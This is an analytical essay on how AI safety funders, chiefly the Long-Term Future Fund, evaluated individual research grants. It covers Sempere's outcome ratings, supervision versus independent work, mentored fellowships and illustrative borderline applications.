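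This makes sense for a small fund, because once larger organisations are willing to fund a subject, another stipend is more likely to replace their money than to add to it. But the history of the autoencoder work shows that a bar based on subject can be imprecise. Smith's listed applications in 2022 were for language-model tools and the effects of rewards, so a stricter rule for interpretability might not have affected either.

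### What the write-ups leave out

Zhang chose the seven highlights, about 5 per cent of the 141 grants in the period, partly to help donors decide whether to give. According to a footnote, they are probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of grants near the funding bar. The highlights include some disappointments. For example, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had not released one for about a year. Even so, four interesting research grants don't show what happened to the dozens of ordinary stipends in the same report.

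Grantees also had some control over what appeared, because public write-ups were optional and, as Bergal and colleagues noted in the December 2021 report, grantees saw the text first. The 2024 report mentions review only by the managers who had investigated each grant. Neither arrangement is an independent evaluation, and the senior researcher's objection is the only outside criticism in the 2024 write-ups. The Mukobi case appears in the EA Forum version of the report by Zhang and colleagues but is missing, without explanation, from the copy on the fund's own website.

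A manager's judgement of a grant can change soon after it is written down. Zhang felt "really good" about a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a prediction-market website, but by June 2023 had become more confused about its value. The team was still doing well, but money for such projects had become scarce, so spending the same $200,000 now meant giving up more.

The managers rarely recorded what they expected to happen without a grant. One exception is the $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom in February 2023 for six months of interpretability research. Thomas Larsen, the manager responsible, expected Bloom to look for other funding if the fund rejected his application, and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen encouraged him to apply for such jobs, but thought he probably wouldn't get one because competition was so strong. Bloom later received more funding, and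 Anthropic's interpretability team mentioned his work in one of its updates. This is good evidence that he used the time well, but it can't show whether an employer would have hired him or whether he would have achieved more in a job.

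## How many grants succeeded

Nuño Sempere made the only published attempt to rate whole rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he looked for evidence of what 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had achieved. The grants totaled $803,650, and the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

Sempere deliberately kept his method quick. He searched for each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, and compared what he found with the fund's published reasons for the grant. He contacted few people and hadn't seen the applications. If a project had changed direction, he gave credit for anything similarly valuable.

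He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. In some cases people had told him things without expecting him to judge the work later. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the evaluation, had received a $70,000 grant in April 2019, which was presumably one of the five.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
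| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little found to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

### The success rate

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) met or beat expectations, and they accounted for 41 per cent of the money. Sempere, however, wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate". He may have included the five omitted grants in the total, which would give 39 per cent of the grants and 33 per cent of the money. But that counts five unrated grants as failures, so 48 per cent is the better figure from his table.

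The rate depends heavily on the six grants about which he found very little.

| Assumption about the six grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All six failed | 48% | 41% |
| Left out of the count | 65% | 63% |
| All six succeeded | 74% | 76% |

Sempere at first tended to assume that a grantee with no visible results had produced none. When he followed up some grants, he found that a few had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. The 48 per cent is therefore probably too low. The 65 per cent is probably too high, because people who finish something have more reason to post it than people who don't. If two of the six had succeeded, the rate would be 57 per cent.

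A web search is an especially weak test of early-career grants, because a newcomer may spend six months learning the mathematics of machine learning, or discover that an approach doesn't work, and have nothing to post online. The grants with unknown outcomes were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the other 17, although one big award could account for the difference.

### What counted as success

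Sempere published two of his ratings as examples. In one, he rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, for videos about alignment, as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. He wrote that the value of the videos probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

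The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin said that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, and that the centre had since become financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, and rated the grant as successful as expected.

Sempere could count a grant as a success because the project's audience grew or because the project survived. Neither example is a research grant, so outsiders can't see how Sempere judged alignment research.

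His classes also measure each grant against expectations, which differ between grants. Six grants did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse. A funder with realistic expectations would get roughly that pattern whether it backed safe projects or risky ones. The table is therefore better evidence that the fund's expectations were reasonable than that its grants did a lot of good.

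Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. To find out, he would have needed to estimate how valuable the successes were. His top class has no upper limit, so one of its six grants could have been worth more than the other 22 combined.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it told donors to expect "no or modest returns" from most grants.

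### How many of the grants were for alignment research

Most of the grants in Sempere's sample had little to do with alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 list, which accounts for most of the money he considered, divides roughly as follows.

| Purpose | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by one person | 4 | $120,000 |
| Training one person in AI and AI safety | 1 | $10,000 |
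| Alignment organisations and a training camp | 3 | $125,000 |
| Other work, including forecasting, AI strategy, biosecurity and community projects | 13 | $620,150 |

The four research stipends were for $30,000 each and went to David Girardo, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and Alex Turner. Sempere didn't name the five grants he left out, so his ratings may not include all four stipends. At least seven of the 28 grants he considered aren't on the April list. The fund's April report mentions two November grants, one to Ought, an alignment non-profit, and one to an AI safety conference. The best estimate is that about four of the 23 grants he rated paid one person to do alignment research, or five counting the training grant.

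Four grants are far too few to estimate a success rate. If two of them had succeeded, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 85 per cent. For all 23 grants, counting the unknown ones as failures, the interval is still about 29 to 67 per cent. Both intervals also depend on treating the grants as a random sample, and commenters pointed out to Sempere that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021.

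Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended three of the four (Girardo, Kunapuli and Srinivasan), wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the quality of their work. That would have been a much better test than a web search, because the three worked on foundational questions that few people could judge. It wouldn't have been fully independent, since the institute received $50,000 in the same round and one of its researchers had recommended Girardo for funding. No such assessment appears to have been published.

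### Experience and clear plans

Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed "seem to have done significantly better". Funders could act on this by letting people pursue a project unpaid, seeing whether they can do it, and paying them afterwards. He noted that this approach has downsides but didn't list them. An obvious one is that it shuts out people who can't afford to work unpaid.

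The finding is plausible, and Turner's application gives an example of such a record. Before applying, he had designed a method for limiting an AI system's side effects and posted reviews of the mathematics textbooks he was studying. Oliver Habryka recommended the grant largely because of how Turner had gone about this work.

Still, Sempere didn't count the successes among experienced and inexperienced grantees, and "significantly" doesn't refer to a statistical test. Experienced people usually have a larger online presence, so a search is more likely to find their work. Sempere also knew each person's record before rating the grant. Because the ratings were relative to expectations, higher ratings for experienced people would suggest that the fund had given experience too little weight when setting those expectations.

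Sempere told readers who asked for more detail that individuals had done better than organisations, though the sample included few organisations. He said people with research projects had mostly done well, and those who had not done well seemed to have vaguer plans. He acknowledged that he might be remembering a plan as vague because it had failed.

These success rates don't show how much difference the grants made. Someone with a strong record is more likely to succeed with a grant, but also more likely to find other funding or do the work anyway. Novices may fail more often, but those who succeed may owe more to the grant. Sempere couldn't compare the two groups because the sample included only one training grant.

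### Why the individual ratings stayed private

Sempere wrote a private version with a rating and reasons for each grantee, and showed it to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He decided against publishing it because grantees might find the ratings unwelcome, unfair or stressful. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public rating could lead other people to treat them worse. He thought most of the unsuccessful grantees had taken a reasonable risk. He also knew his judgements were speculative, and a mistaken rating could harm someone out of proportion to its value.

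These are good reasons, especially in a field where the same few people act as employers, referees and funders. But they leave nobody else able to check the ratings, correct a mistake or tell which grants were for alignment. A count of outcomes by type of work would have answered part of the question, but with only four research stipends, even that might have revealed individual ratings.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund checked its grants

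The Long-Term Future Fund had better information than Sempere, because every grantee had to report how they spent the money. Sempere suggested using those reports to make future evaluations easier. But the fund reviewed grants in detail only when grantees applied for renewal, and one of its managers expected in 2020 that most grants would never be renewed, because many were for career changes or one-off projects.

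Renewal applicants are also an unrepresentative sample of grantees. Someone who discovers after four months that research doesn't suit them has no reason to reapply, and neither does someone who gets a job at an AI company. A fund that looks closely only at returning grantees will therefore miss many of its clearest failures and some of its best successes.

The managers informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. One manager wanted to do this more systematically. They thought the fund should study grants that had divided the managers or that the managers hoped to repeat, to improve its decisions, and grants that donors had criticised or that involved possible conflicts of interest, to answer to its donors. Neither selection would give an overall success rate, which requires a random sample or every grant in a round.

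One reason the fund made no formal forecasts was the time they take. A manager who had tried forecasting at LessWrong said a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours to write, partly because colleagues had trouble agreeing on what to measure. At that rate, writing a set for each of the 263 grants the fund made in the year to March 2023 would have taken 1,300 to 2,600 hours, much of its small staff's working time.

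One participant in the session suggested a simpler forecast, predicting whether a trusted outsider would rate their excitement about the grant at 7 out of 10 or higher a year later. This takes a minute to write, and the outsider is less likely than the manager to excuse a disappointing result. One manager wanted to try quick forecasts on about half the grants, and another thought forecasting made sense for the larger ones.

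Another manager argued that the scores from −5 to +5 already provided much of the value of a forecast. The scores recorded how much a manager expected from a grant, but they weren't tied to a particular result or date, so no later event could prove one wrong. The fund could still have checked whether grants with high scores turned out better than those with low ones, although it hasn't published a comparison.

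### Open Philanthropy's lighter check-ins

Open Philanthropy originally expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant, but gave up the idea after a few years, as Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*. Instead, a staff member would call the grantee informally about every six months and record updates, lessons and impacts. An update was anything that raised or lowered expectations for the grant. A lesson was a change in how the investigator thought about giving, and an impact was a major milestone that had probably made the world better. Publishing a paper counted only as an update.

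Davis's main argument was that, under hits-based giving, a funder can learn little from one failure. If a grant had a 50 per cent chance of working and didn't work, the funder may have nothing to learn from it. That is true of a single grant, but much less true of a group. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants and estimates that each has an even chance of success. If those estimates were right, four or fewer grants would succeed less than once in a hundred times, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Hits-based giving is a reason not to study each small grant closely, but it makes adding up the results more important.

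When a grant came up for renewal, Open Philanthropy's investigator scored the predictions made at the start, which the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't do. But Open Philanthropy planned to publish mainly the unusually clear results, and Davis's examples cover subjects such as monetary policy and hens' cages, with nothing on individual alignment researchers.

One of those examples also shows that the verdict on a grant can change with time. Open Philanthropy funded a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, and ended its support after only 58 did. Two of the farms involved then secured 59 more visas without that support. Funders could similarly misjudge a researcher's stipend if they assess it as soon as it runs out.

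### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, examined the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. It recommended the fund and decided to give it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. The evaluators also wanted it to record its reasoning more fully and answer applicants faster. They attributed both problems to the fund's struggle to keep up with a rise in applications.

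Giving What We Can endorsed a grantmaker without giving a success rate for its grants. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it examined, much of that time on planning and correspondence. It looked for a clearly better option for donors and found none.

The organisation's companion report on a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), explains why results are hard to judge. According to Townsend, experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. Much of the work is new, its effects are hard to trace, and there are no widely accepted measures. Townsend also acknowledged that the evaluators lacked deep expertise in the subject.

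Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund. It had a conflict of interest in that comparison, because it had started the Longview fund in 2022 and managed its publicity until partway through the evaluation. The evidence was also too limited to show much about how either fund's grants turned out.

### The lack of later studies

Nobody appears to have published a later outcome study of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, or a survey of its grantees. The 23 grants Sempere evaluated are less than 3 per cent of the 820 or more that the fund made in its lifetime, and about 2 per cent of the money. All of them came before the fund's fastest growth. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, when upskilling grants had become common. No one has publicly rated those 327 grants.

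The Long-Term Future Fund began some reviews of its past grants, with a particular interest in upskilling grants, and wanted outside groups to take part to reduce bias. It was unhappy with the work it commissioned. Its closing announcement in August 2026 described its track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement, but gave no figures on how the grants had gone.

The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page states that the 2023 recommendation of its predecessor doesn't carry over to the new fund, which has different managers and a narrower remit. Giving What We Can had hoped to complete several evaluations of funders in this area during 2026 and approached eight candidates, but fell short. It expects to evaluate the new fund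 in early 2027, once there are some grants to review.

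## What grantmakers say about supervision and working alone

No funder appears to have compared supervised grantees with those who worked alone, so the debate over whether people can do good research by themselves rests mainly on grantmakers' opinions. They argued about it most fully in December 2020, when managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took questions on the EA Forum.

### Three positions in December 2020

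Adam Gleave thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. Before funding someone to work alone for long, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He had a hunch that most independent researchers got less done than they would in an organisation, but he accepted that many couldn't join one because of where they lived or a lack of vacancies. He saw the grants as a bridge for people who weren't quite ready for a job but probably would be in a few years.

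Asya Bergal was keener on independent grants, partly because of the shortage of entry-level jobs. Bergal agreed that the grants filled a gap while organisations grew, so the two differed more about how strict to be than about the facts.

Oliver Habryka went further, saying that much of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited people working alone or in small teams. He thought the subject needed many people exploring many directions, and that online forums let them contribute without an organisation. He compared this to academic funding, which also often goes to individuals. But elsewhere he called working independently a trap for some people, who could waste their talent and have a bad time.

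The comparison with academic grants is a good argument for letting individuals choose their own projects, but a poor one for doing without an institution. A university researcher who wins a grant has usually completed a supervised doctorate, and still has a department and colleagues. Someone on a first alignment stipend may have none of these.

Habryka also preferred small individual grants for reasons unrelated to how well people work alone. Few other funders would make such grants, and he thought the managers were better at judging individuals than organisations, because they could quickly find references through their own networks. Those would be good reasons for the fund to specialise in individuals even if Gleave was right about productivity.

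Gleave reported that some of his colleagues thought independent researchers were more productive, for instance because universities and companies gave their staff bad incentives. Both sides could be right, since an institution may push researchers towards less important questions while helping them answer those questions better. The first effect probably hurts a theorist with an unfashionable idea more than a newcomer to experiments on language models, who stands to gain a lot from working with someone who has run such experiments before.

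### The shortage of mentors

Gleave estimated that safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year. He had seen research taught successfully only through apprenticeships, such as a doctorate or a place on a team of experienced researchers. Senior researchers could take on more trainees if the trainees helped one another, but he doubted this would more than double the growth rate. Technology start-ups grow faster because they don't have to teach each new employee to program.

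At those rates, an organisation with 50 researchers can add five to 15 a year. If more people apply, it can choose better ones, but it can't necessarily hire more. Gleave suggested that many junior people should instead do a PhD on any AI topic with a good supervisor and move into safety research afterwards, although that would take three to five years.

This is a problem for the argument from scarce jobs. If jobs are scarce because mentors are scarce, a stipend gives a rejected applicant an income but no mentoring. The shortage means that many rejected applicants are capable, but not that six months alone will teach them to do research. Gleave concluded that he would rather help organisations grow faster. Bergal wanted to fund good people to start organisations and become mentors, but was also interested in an experiment in which the fund would advertise specific projects and pay people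 to carry them out without much mentoring.

Gleave estimated that organisations would start to catch up between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund saw some sign of this by December 2024, when it wrote that companies, universities and governments were becoming more willing to hire junior researchers and train them on the job, but progress was uneven. In a comment under the 2024 payout report by Zhang and colleagues, a member of the fund's team wrote that a job in an existing organisation was often a better fit for applicants than independent work. They added that AI governance had enough organisations to take on many junior people, but technical safety had only a handful.

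### The founders who had no mentors

One participant in the 2020 session replied to Gleave that the people who started the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in AI safety, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. The participant saw an organisation as simply a collaboration between independent researchers that has become permanent.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Over the following decade or so, a handful of established academics brought the subject to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Nobody could have mentored the earliest of them in alignment, because the field didn't exist yet.

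Established academics, however, had already learned to do research in another subject, usually from a supervisor. They are a good precedent for an experienced physicist who moves into alignment, but not for a recent graduate who has never finished a research project. Yudkowsky, who is largely self-taught, is closer to the recent graduate's case.

The argument is also based only on people who succeeded. Nobody counted those who tried to work on alignment alone and gave up. Five successful founders might have come from ten attempts or from five hundred, and a funder choosing whom to support would need to know which. The founders, whom the participant offered as a "proof of concept", do prove that it can be done, but that is consistent with Gleave's claim, which was only that it was hard.

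Newcomers today can take courses and read two decades of published work, none of which the founders had. But they also have more to learn before producing anything new, and may be competing with well-equipped teams at AI companies.

Gleave's view has a similar weakness. Organisations choose their staff from many applicants, so their researchers would probably outperform independent ones even if the workplace added nothing. Nuño Sempere's impression that individuals had done better than organisations in the fund's early rounds doesn't settle the question either, because he was comparing grants for individuals with grants for whole organisations.

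Gleave knew the evidence was thin and wanted someone to bring together existing research on how major breakthroughs had happened and how academic funding affects incentives. He didn't expect a definitive answer, and said he would need to trust the judgement of the people involved or see people with different starting views reach similar conclusions.

### What an organisation provides

An organisation usually provides supervision, peers and a workplace, and holds researchers accountable for their results. A grantee can have some of these without the others, but people who argue about organisations and independence often treat them as a single kind of support.

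A research supervisor is a more experienced researcher who discusses the work regularly with the grantee, and can warn them in the first month that a question is too broad or has already been answered. Peers help in other ways, such as by sharing code or catching mistakes. LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, provide some contact with peers, but readers there often see a project only after the researcher has written it up. Gleave said that he might become more enthusiastic about long-term independent research if flourishing communities of independent researchers formed. He thought the forums helped, but that working alone was still much worse than working for an organisation.

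A job at an institution provides a salary and administration and helps with later applications, but it doesn't necessarily include supervision. A board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, explained in the 2020 session that such institutes administer academic grants for affiliated researchers, who in effect still work independently. The institutes can also act as formal employers, which may help researchers get health cover or welfare benefits. Some doctoral students have a department and a supervisor, but the supervisor knows little about alignment. The participant who cited the founders regarded these students as more or less independent researchers.

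The Long-Term Future Fund held grantees accountable only after the fact, through progress reports and renewal reviews. A report at the end of six months comes too late to fix a project that went wrong in the second week. Gleave wanted the fund to be more closely involved with about a tenth of applications, offering strategic advice as well as oversight. He was thinking mainly of organisations that would depend on the fund for much of their budget, so most people on stipends would still have had little contact with it.

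Habryka preferred to make researchers accountable to their peers. Asked how he would spend $1 billion, he said he would put some of it into paying people who did their research mainly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with a system of peer evaluation. That might have shown funders much more clearly which grantees were doing good work, but it would not have given a beginner anyone to turn to halfway through a project.

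The guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes independent researchers as self-employed people who must decide for themselves what is worth doing and usually have to devise their own research agenda. It treats this lack of direction as a very big advantage for its intended readers, and acknowledges that others enter the field with mentors. Gleave would probably have agreed with the description, but he doubted that many applicants would thrive in those conditions.

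### How many grantees named a supervisor

The grant list Zhang and colleagues published for May 2023 to March 2024 gives some idea of how common supervision was. It has about 70 grants to individuals for technical alignment research or training, including grants for degrees and grants with no stated length.

| Support named in the description | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor, mentor or adviser | 5 | Bilal Chughtai (twice), Nathaniel Monson, Cole Wyeth |
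| A host group or outside collaborator | 6 | Zachary Furman, Sienka Dounia |
| MATS, but no particular person or host | 14 | Arjun Panickssery, Danielle Ensign |
| None of these | about 45 | Nicky Pochinkov, Thomas Kwa, John Wentworth |

Chughtai's two grants are the clearest examples of supervised independent research. In August 2023 he received $48,084 for six months to study how language models spread a single function across several attention heads, the components that move information between words. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was to supervise the project, and Chughtai would work on it with Alan Cooney. The goal was a conference paper. A second grant, listed that October, gave him $42,460 for interpretability research with mentoring from the computer scientist David Bau. Chughtai had a supervisor but no employer for this work, an arrangement that Gleave's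 choice between an organisation and working alone does not include.

The other named supervisors were mostly academics. Monson received $70,000 to spend six months moving into alignment, with advice from the head of a machine-learning centre at the University of Maryland. Wyeth was doing a PhD under Professor Hutter. The fifth grant paid an anonymous researcher $7,400 for four months of part-time work under Nanda, extending a MATS project.

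The second row is a looser category. These grantees had someone to work with, but it is unclear from the descriptions how much direction they received. Furman was joining Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne, where he probably had regular guidance. Dounia received $8,500 to move from Chad to London and work with Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Jay Bailey was joining an interpretability project led by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher whom the fund had also supported.

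All these figures are minimums, because grantees usually wrote their own one- or two-sentence descriptions when they applied and had no particular reason to mention a supervisor. The 14 people who named only MATS had worked with a mentor during the programme, and some may have kept in touch. The last row includes a few students who would normally have had a supervisor, and three people on projects at AI Safety Camp, which organises research in teams. However, a named mentor might have met the grantee every week or only twice. The fund often supported people who named no supervisor, but the list doesn't show how many of them were working alone.

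### What the funders required

Neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor Open Philanthropy appears to have made supervision a formal condition of its individual grants. The Long-Term Future Fund did attach a different condition to Cindy Wu's grant of $5,004 for four months of safety research, requiring her to spend at least one month on unpaid projects. No grant on the 2023–24 list has a similar condition about supervision.

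The managers did treat supervision as an advantage. In the 2023 question session hosted by Zhang, one manager wanted junior people planning independent research in AI governance to have experience of fairly independent work and access to good mentors, because people with these were less likely to lose direction or become depressed. In an answer about pay for graduate students in the same session, a manager said that many grantees had gone to graduate school mainly because it was one of the few places with good technical mentoring in subjects close to AI safety, and that they cared less than most students about academic prestige. The managers had also weighed Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree against independent work.

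A fund that gives too much weight to whether applicants already have a mentor may end up supporting people who need its help less. People at well-known universities or with friends in the field find mentors most easily, and they are also the most likely to find a job or other funding.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* sets out the 2026 terms of a programme that dates from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and academic transcripts, and answer some further questions. They don't need a supervisor's letter, and the programme explicitly supports studying alone. One of its example applicants is a recent physics PhD graduate who wants six months of funding for a self-guided course in machine learning and some interpretability projects.

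The same page profiles four past recipients, all of whom went on to work inside organisations. Bryce Cai had planned to spend three to six months on introductory safety projects, but during the grant he dropped that plan to accept an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which led to a full-time job. Robi Rahman combined part-time study with internships, and Cecil Abungu spent six months at each of two research institutes. Alexandra Souly took a master's degree and worked with PhD students at a university laboratory. The funder chose these stories because they had gone well, so they can't show how often the grants work. But each grant gave its recipient time to find an institution, which is close to what Gleave meant by a bridge, without requiring supervision.

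### The case for mentored programmes

In August 2025, two years after joining Open Philanthropy, Julian Hazell argued in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that donors should put more money into fellowships and similar training programmes (Hazell, 2025). He wrote that organisations were competing for a small pool of people who could be useful immediately, while many talented people couldn't get in because they lacked training, connections and knowledge of the field. He thought that even a three-month fellowship could give some of them much of what they lacked.

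He gave three further reasons. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will matter most, and skilled people can move between approaches. Former fellows often train others. And three months of a fellow's salary is small compared with the value of changing the direction of a career.

Little published evidence supported the argument. Hazell wrote that the returns had surprised him once he looked into the numbers, but he didn't include costs or results for any programme. He mentioned at least four cases in about a year where an AI safety organisation's fellowship had drawn an exceptional number of applications, and added that this wasn't the norm. He also largely credited one such programme with his own start in the field. Large numbers of applications are good evidence that people want fellowships, but not that fellowships make people better researchers.

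One commenter, Michael Dickens, questioned the record of Horizon, a fellowship that Hazell had recommended to smaller donors. Dickens didn't doubt that its fellows were talented or found important jobs, but worried that they might not use those jobs to reduce the risks from AI. Another commenter who had recommended Horizon replied that the best measures of such a programme were where participants ended up soon afterwards and how good they seemed. Little of the information about how good they seemed could be made public, and the commenter admitted that this was not a very satisfying answer.

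Dickens also cited figures for former MATS participants, 80 per cent of whom were working on AI safety and 10 per cent on making AI more capable. Those numbers are encouraging, but a selective programme would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Another reader asked whether applying was a good use of 5,000 people's time. If 5,000 people compete for 50 places, the programme can take the 1 per cent it rates highest, many of whom might have entered the field anyway. A programme could learn more by taking applicants it rated equally and randomly giving some a mentored place and others a stipend of the same cost. None of the funders appears to have tried this.

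Fellowships also take up mentors' time, which Gleave thought was in short supply. Former fellows can partly make up for this by training others, as Hazell points out, but how much they help depends on how many become mentors. If each mentor takes two people a year and one in ten of those eventually becomes a mentor, the number of mentors grows by at most a fifth a year, which is within Gleave's original range.

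Hazell didn't compare fellowships with stipends for independent research, and several of his examples were about policy. So his post is better evidence of what excited a grantmaker at the largest funder than of whether alignment researchers do worse when they work alone.

Mentored programmes can also reduce the freedom that attracts people to independent work. Anthropic planned to start the first cohort of its fellowship for AI safety researchers in March 2025, with fellows working 40 hours a week. The company matches each fellow with a mentor, and mentors lead the projects in research areas the company selects. Fellows get supervision and close contact with a leading laboratory. But a field that relied on such programmes would have fewer people in a position to criticise AI companies, and having such critics was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's main reasons for supporting research outside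 those companies.

Many people now do both, starting in a mentored programme and continuing on a grant. Pivotal's own recruitment notice, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, says that 70 per cent of recent fellows went on to fully funded extensions of up to six months. This figure doesn't measure what they produced with the extra funding. The Long-Term Future Fund similarly shifted from funding beginners to funding people with some training. In December 2024 it admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and thought that mentoring and organisational structure probably added a lot of value for trainees.

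### From training people to starting organisations

By August 2026, funders were less worried about how to train individuals. In its closing announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund noted that other grantmakers had set up large programmes for career transitions and technical safety. The fund still wanted individuals to have somewhere to apply at any time without an introduction.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund that month, it argued more bluntly that the field had plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but too few organisations that could hire people and run projects. It expected a great deal of new money from people who had become rich through AI, and thought the field wasn't ready to spend it. Coefficient Giving similarly complained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted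 done.

These funders described a shortage of places to spend money, whereas Gleave had described a shortage of mentors. The two shortages are connected, because a new organisation with no experienced researchers can't supervise many beginners. More organisations would help people who are ready for a job sooner than people who still need a mentor.

The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, and its launch announcement doesn't mention a supervision requirement. The fund offers grantees some help, reasoning that a funder who has seen many similar projects can make introductions and tell them what usually goes wrong.

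## Applications close to the funding line

Between August 2023 and November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published three sets of example applications near its funding bar, all from fictional applicants. The examples show how the fund treated people with a respectable record and a reasonable project, who rarely feature in its write-ups of successful grants.

### Why the fund invented its examples

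The fund wanted donors to judge it by what their next dollar would buy. It thought that donors often imagine they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best. Publishing real borderline applications would have corrected this more directly, but it would also have revealed whose applications had nearly failed. Even some successful applicants asked to appear anonymously. Zhang and colleagues recorded 25 such grantees in 2023–24, who received $790,251 in total.

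For the August 2023 post, Caleb Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Parikh and Linchuan Zhang picked applications at random from each part of the ranking, and Zhang then altered and merged them. Each example from November 2023 drew on one to three real applications. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund told readers to assume that every proper noun was invented.

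Merging applications damages the evidence more than changing names does. If an example combines one applicant's publications with another's budget, the fund may never have considered that combination, so readers can't use it to infer how much weight the fund gives to publications. The November 2023 examples were also some of the most promising applications the fund had turned down, so they are probably stronger than the typical near miss. The August examples were chosen at random from applications, without weighting by dollars, so small grants may be overrepresented relative to their share of the money. A reader who raised this point calculated that the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, and Zhang agreed that the criticism was fair.

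### What each level of fundraising would buy

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund described five possible budgets for the next six months, with examples of the projects each would add. A larger budget meant a lower bar for funding. If the fund raised $1.2 million, for instance, it would pay for everything listed at $100,000 and $1 million, plus about $200,000 worth of the projects listed at $5 million. The table gives one alignment example for each budget.

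| Six-month budget | Funding bar | Example added at this level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not stated | Highly recommended computer science PhD graduate, one year of independent research on how advanced models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Researcher with a machine-learning PhD, one year on a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Recent master's graduate, nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
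| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Computer science PhD graduate, one year moving into agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems | $85,000 |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Junior software engineer, six months of alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 |

The fund's bar that August was 2.9, so it would have rejected the master's graduate, whom it would have accepted a month or two earlier. The agent foundations applicant had already received a grant to learn machine-learning safety, "without substantial results", but would still have received a second grant under the bar used before November 2022. The fund would have rejected the software engineer under every bar it had ever used, even though the engineer had a place at a well-regarded institution.

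The order is only approximate because managers scored the clear cases loosely. The short descriptions also leave out most of what the fund knew about how well each person suited the project.

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant: a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research or take an introductory course in AI safety. They have been to reading groups or conferences and seem more able than average, but have done nothing exceptional. Sometimes a fairly prominent researcher is mentoring them and is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and advisers don't share that excitement. Zhang thought the median such application would have narrowly passed before November 2022 but fallen slightly short of the 2.5 bar.

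### Five alignment applications

In one of the November 2023 examples, a researcher asked for $50,000 over nine months, a modest $5,600 or so a month, to study knowledge in language models and build lie detectors for them. The applicant had two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three of a competition at a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier, smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well, but its results were not in the top 5 per cent of what grantees had produced the previous year, and the fund rejected the application. Most grantees would fail that comparison, which suggests how high the standard for a second grant had become when money was short.

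A manager's notes from the same month describe a theorist who wanted $50,000 for six months to apply theoretical ideas about agency to existing machine-learning models. The theorist had a fairly impressive record and a very strong recommendation from an expert the managers respected. The managers narrowly voted against the grant, and the notes don't include a reason. One possible concern is that success in theory is weaker evidence of skill with working models.

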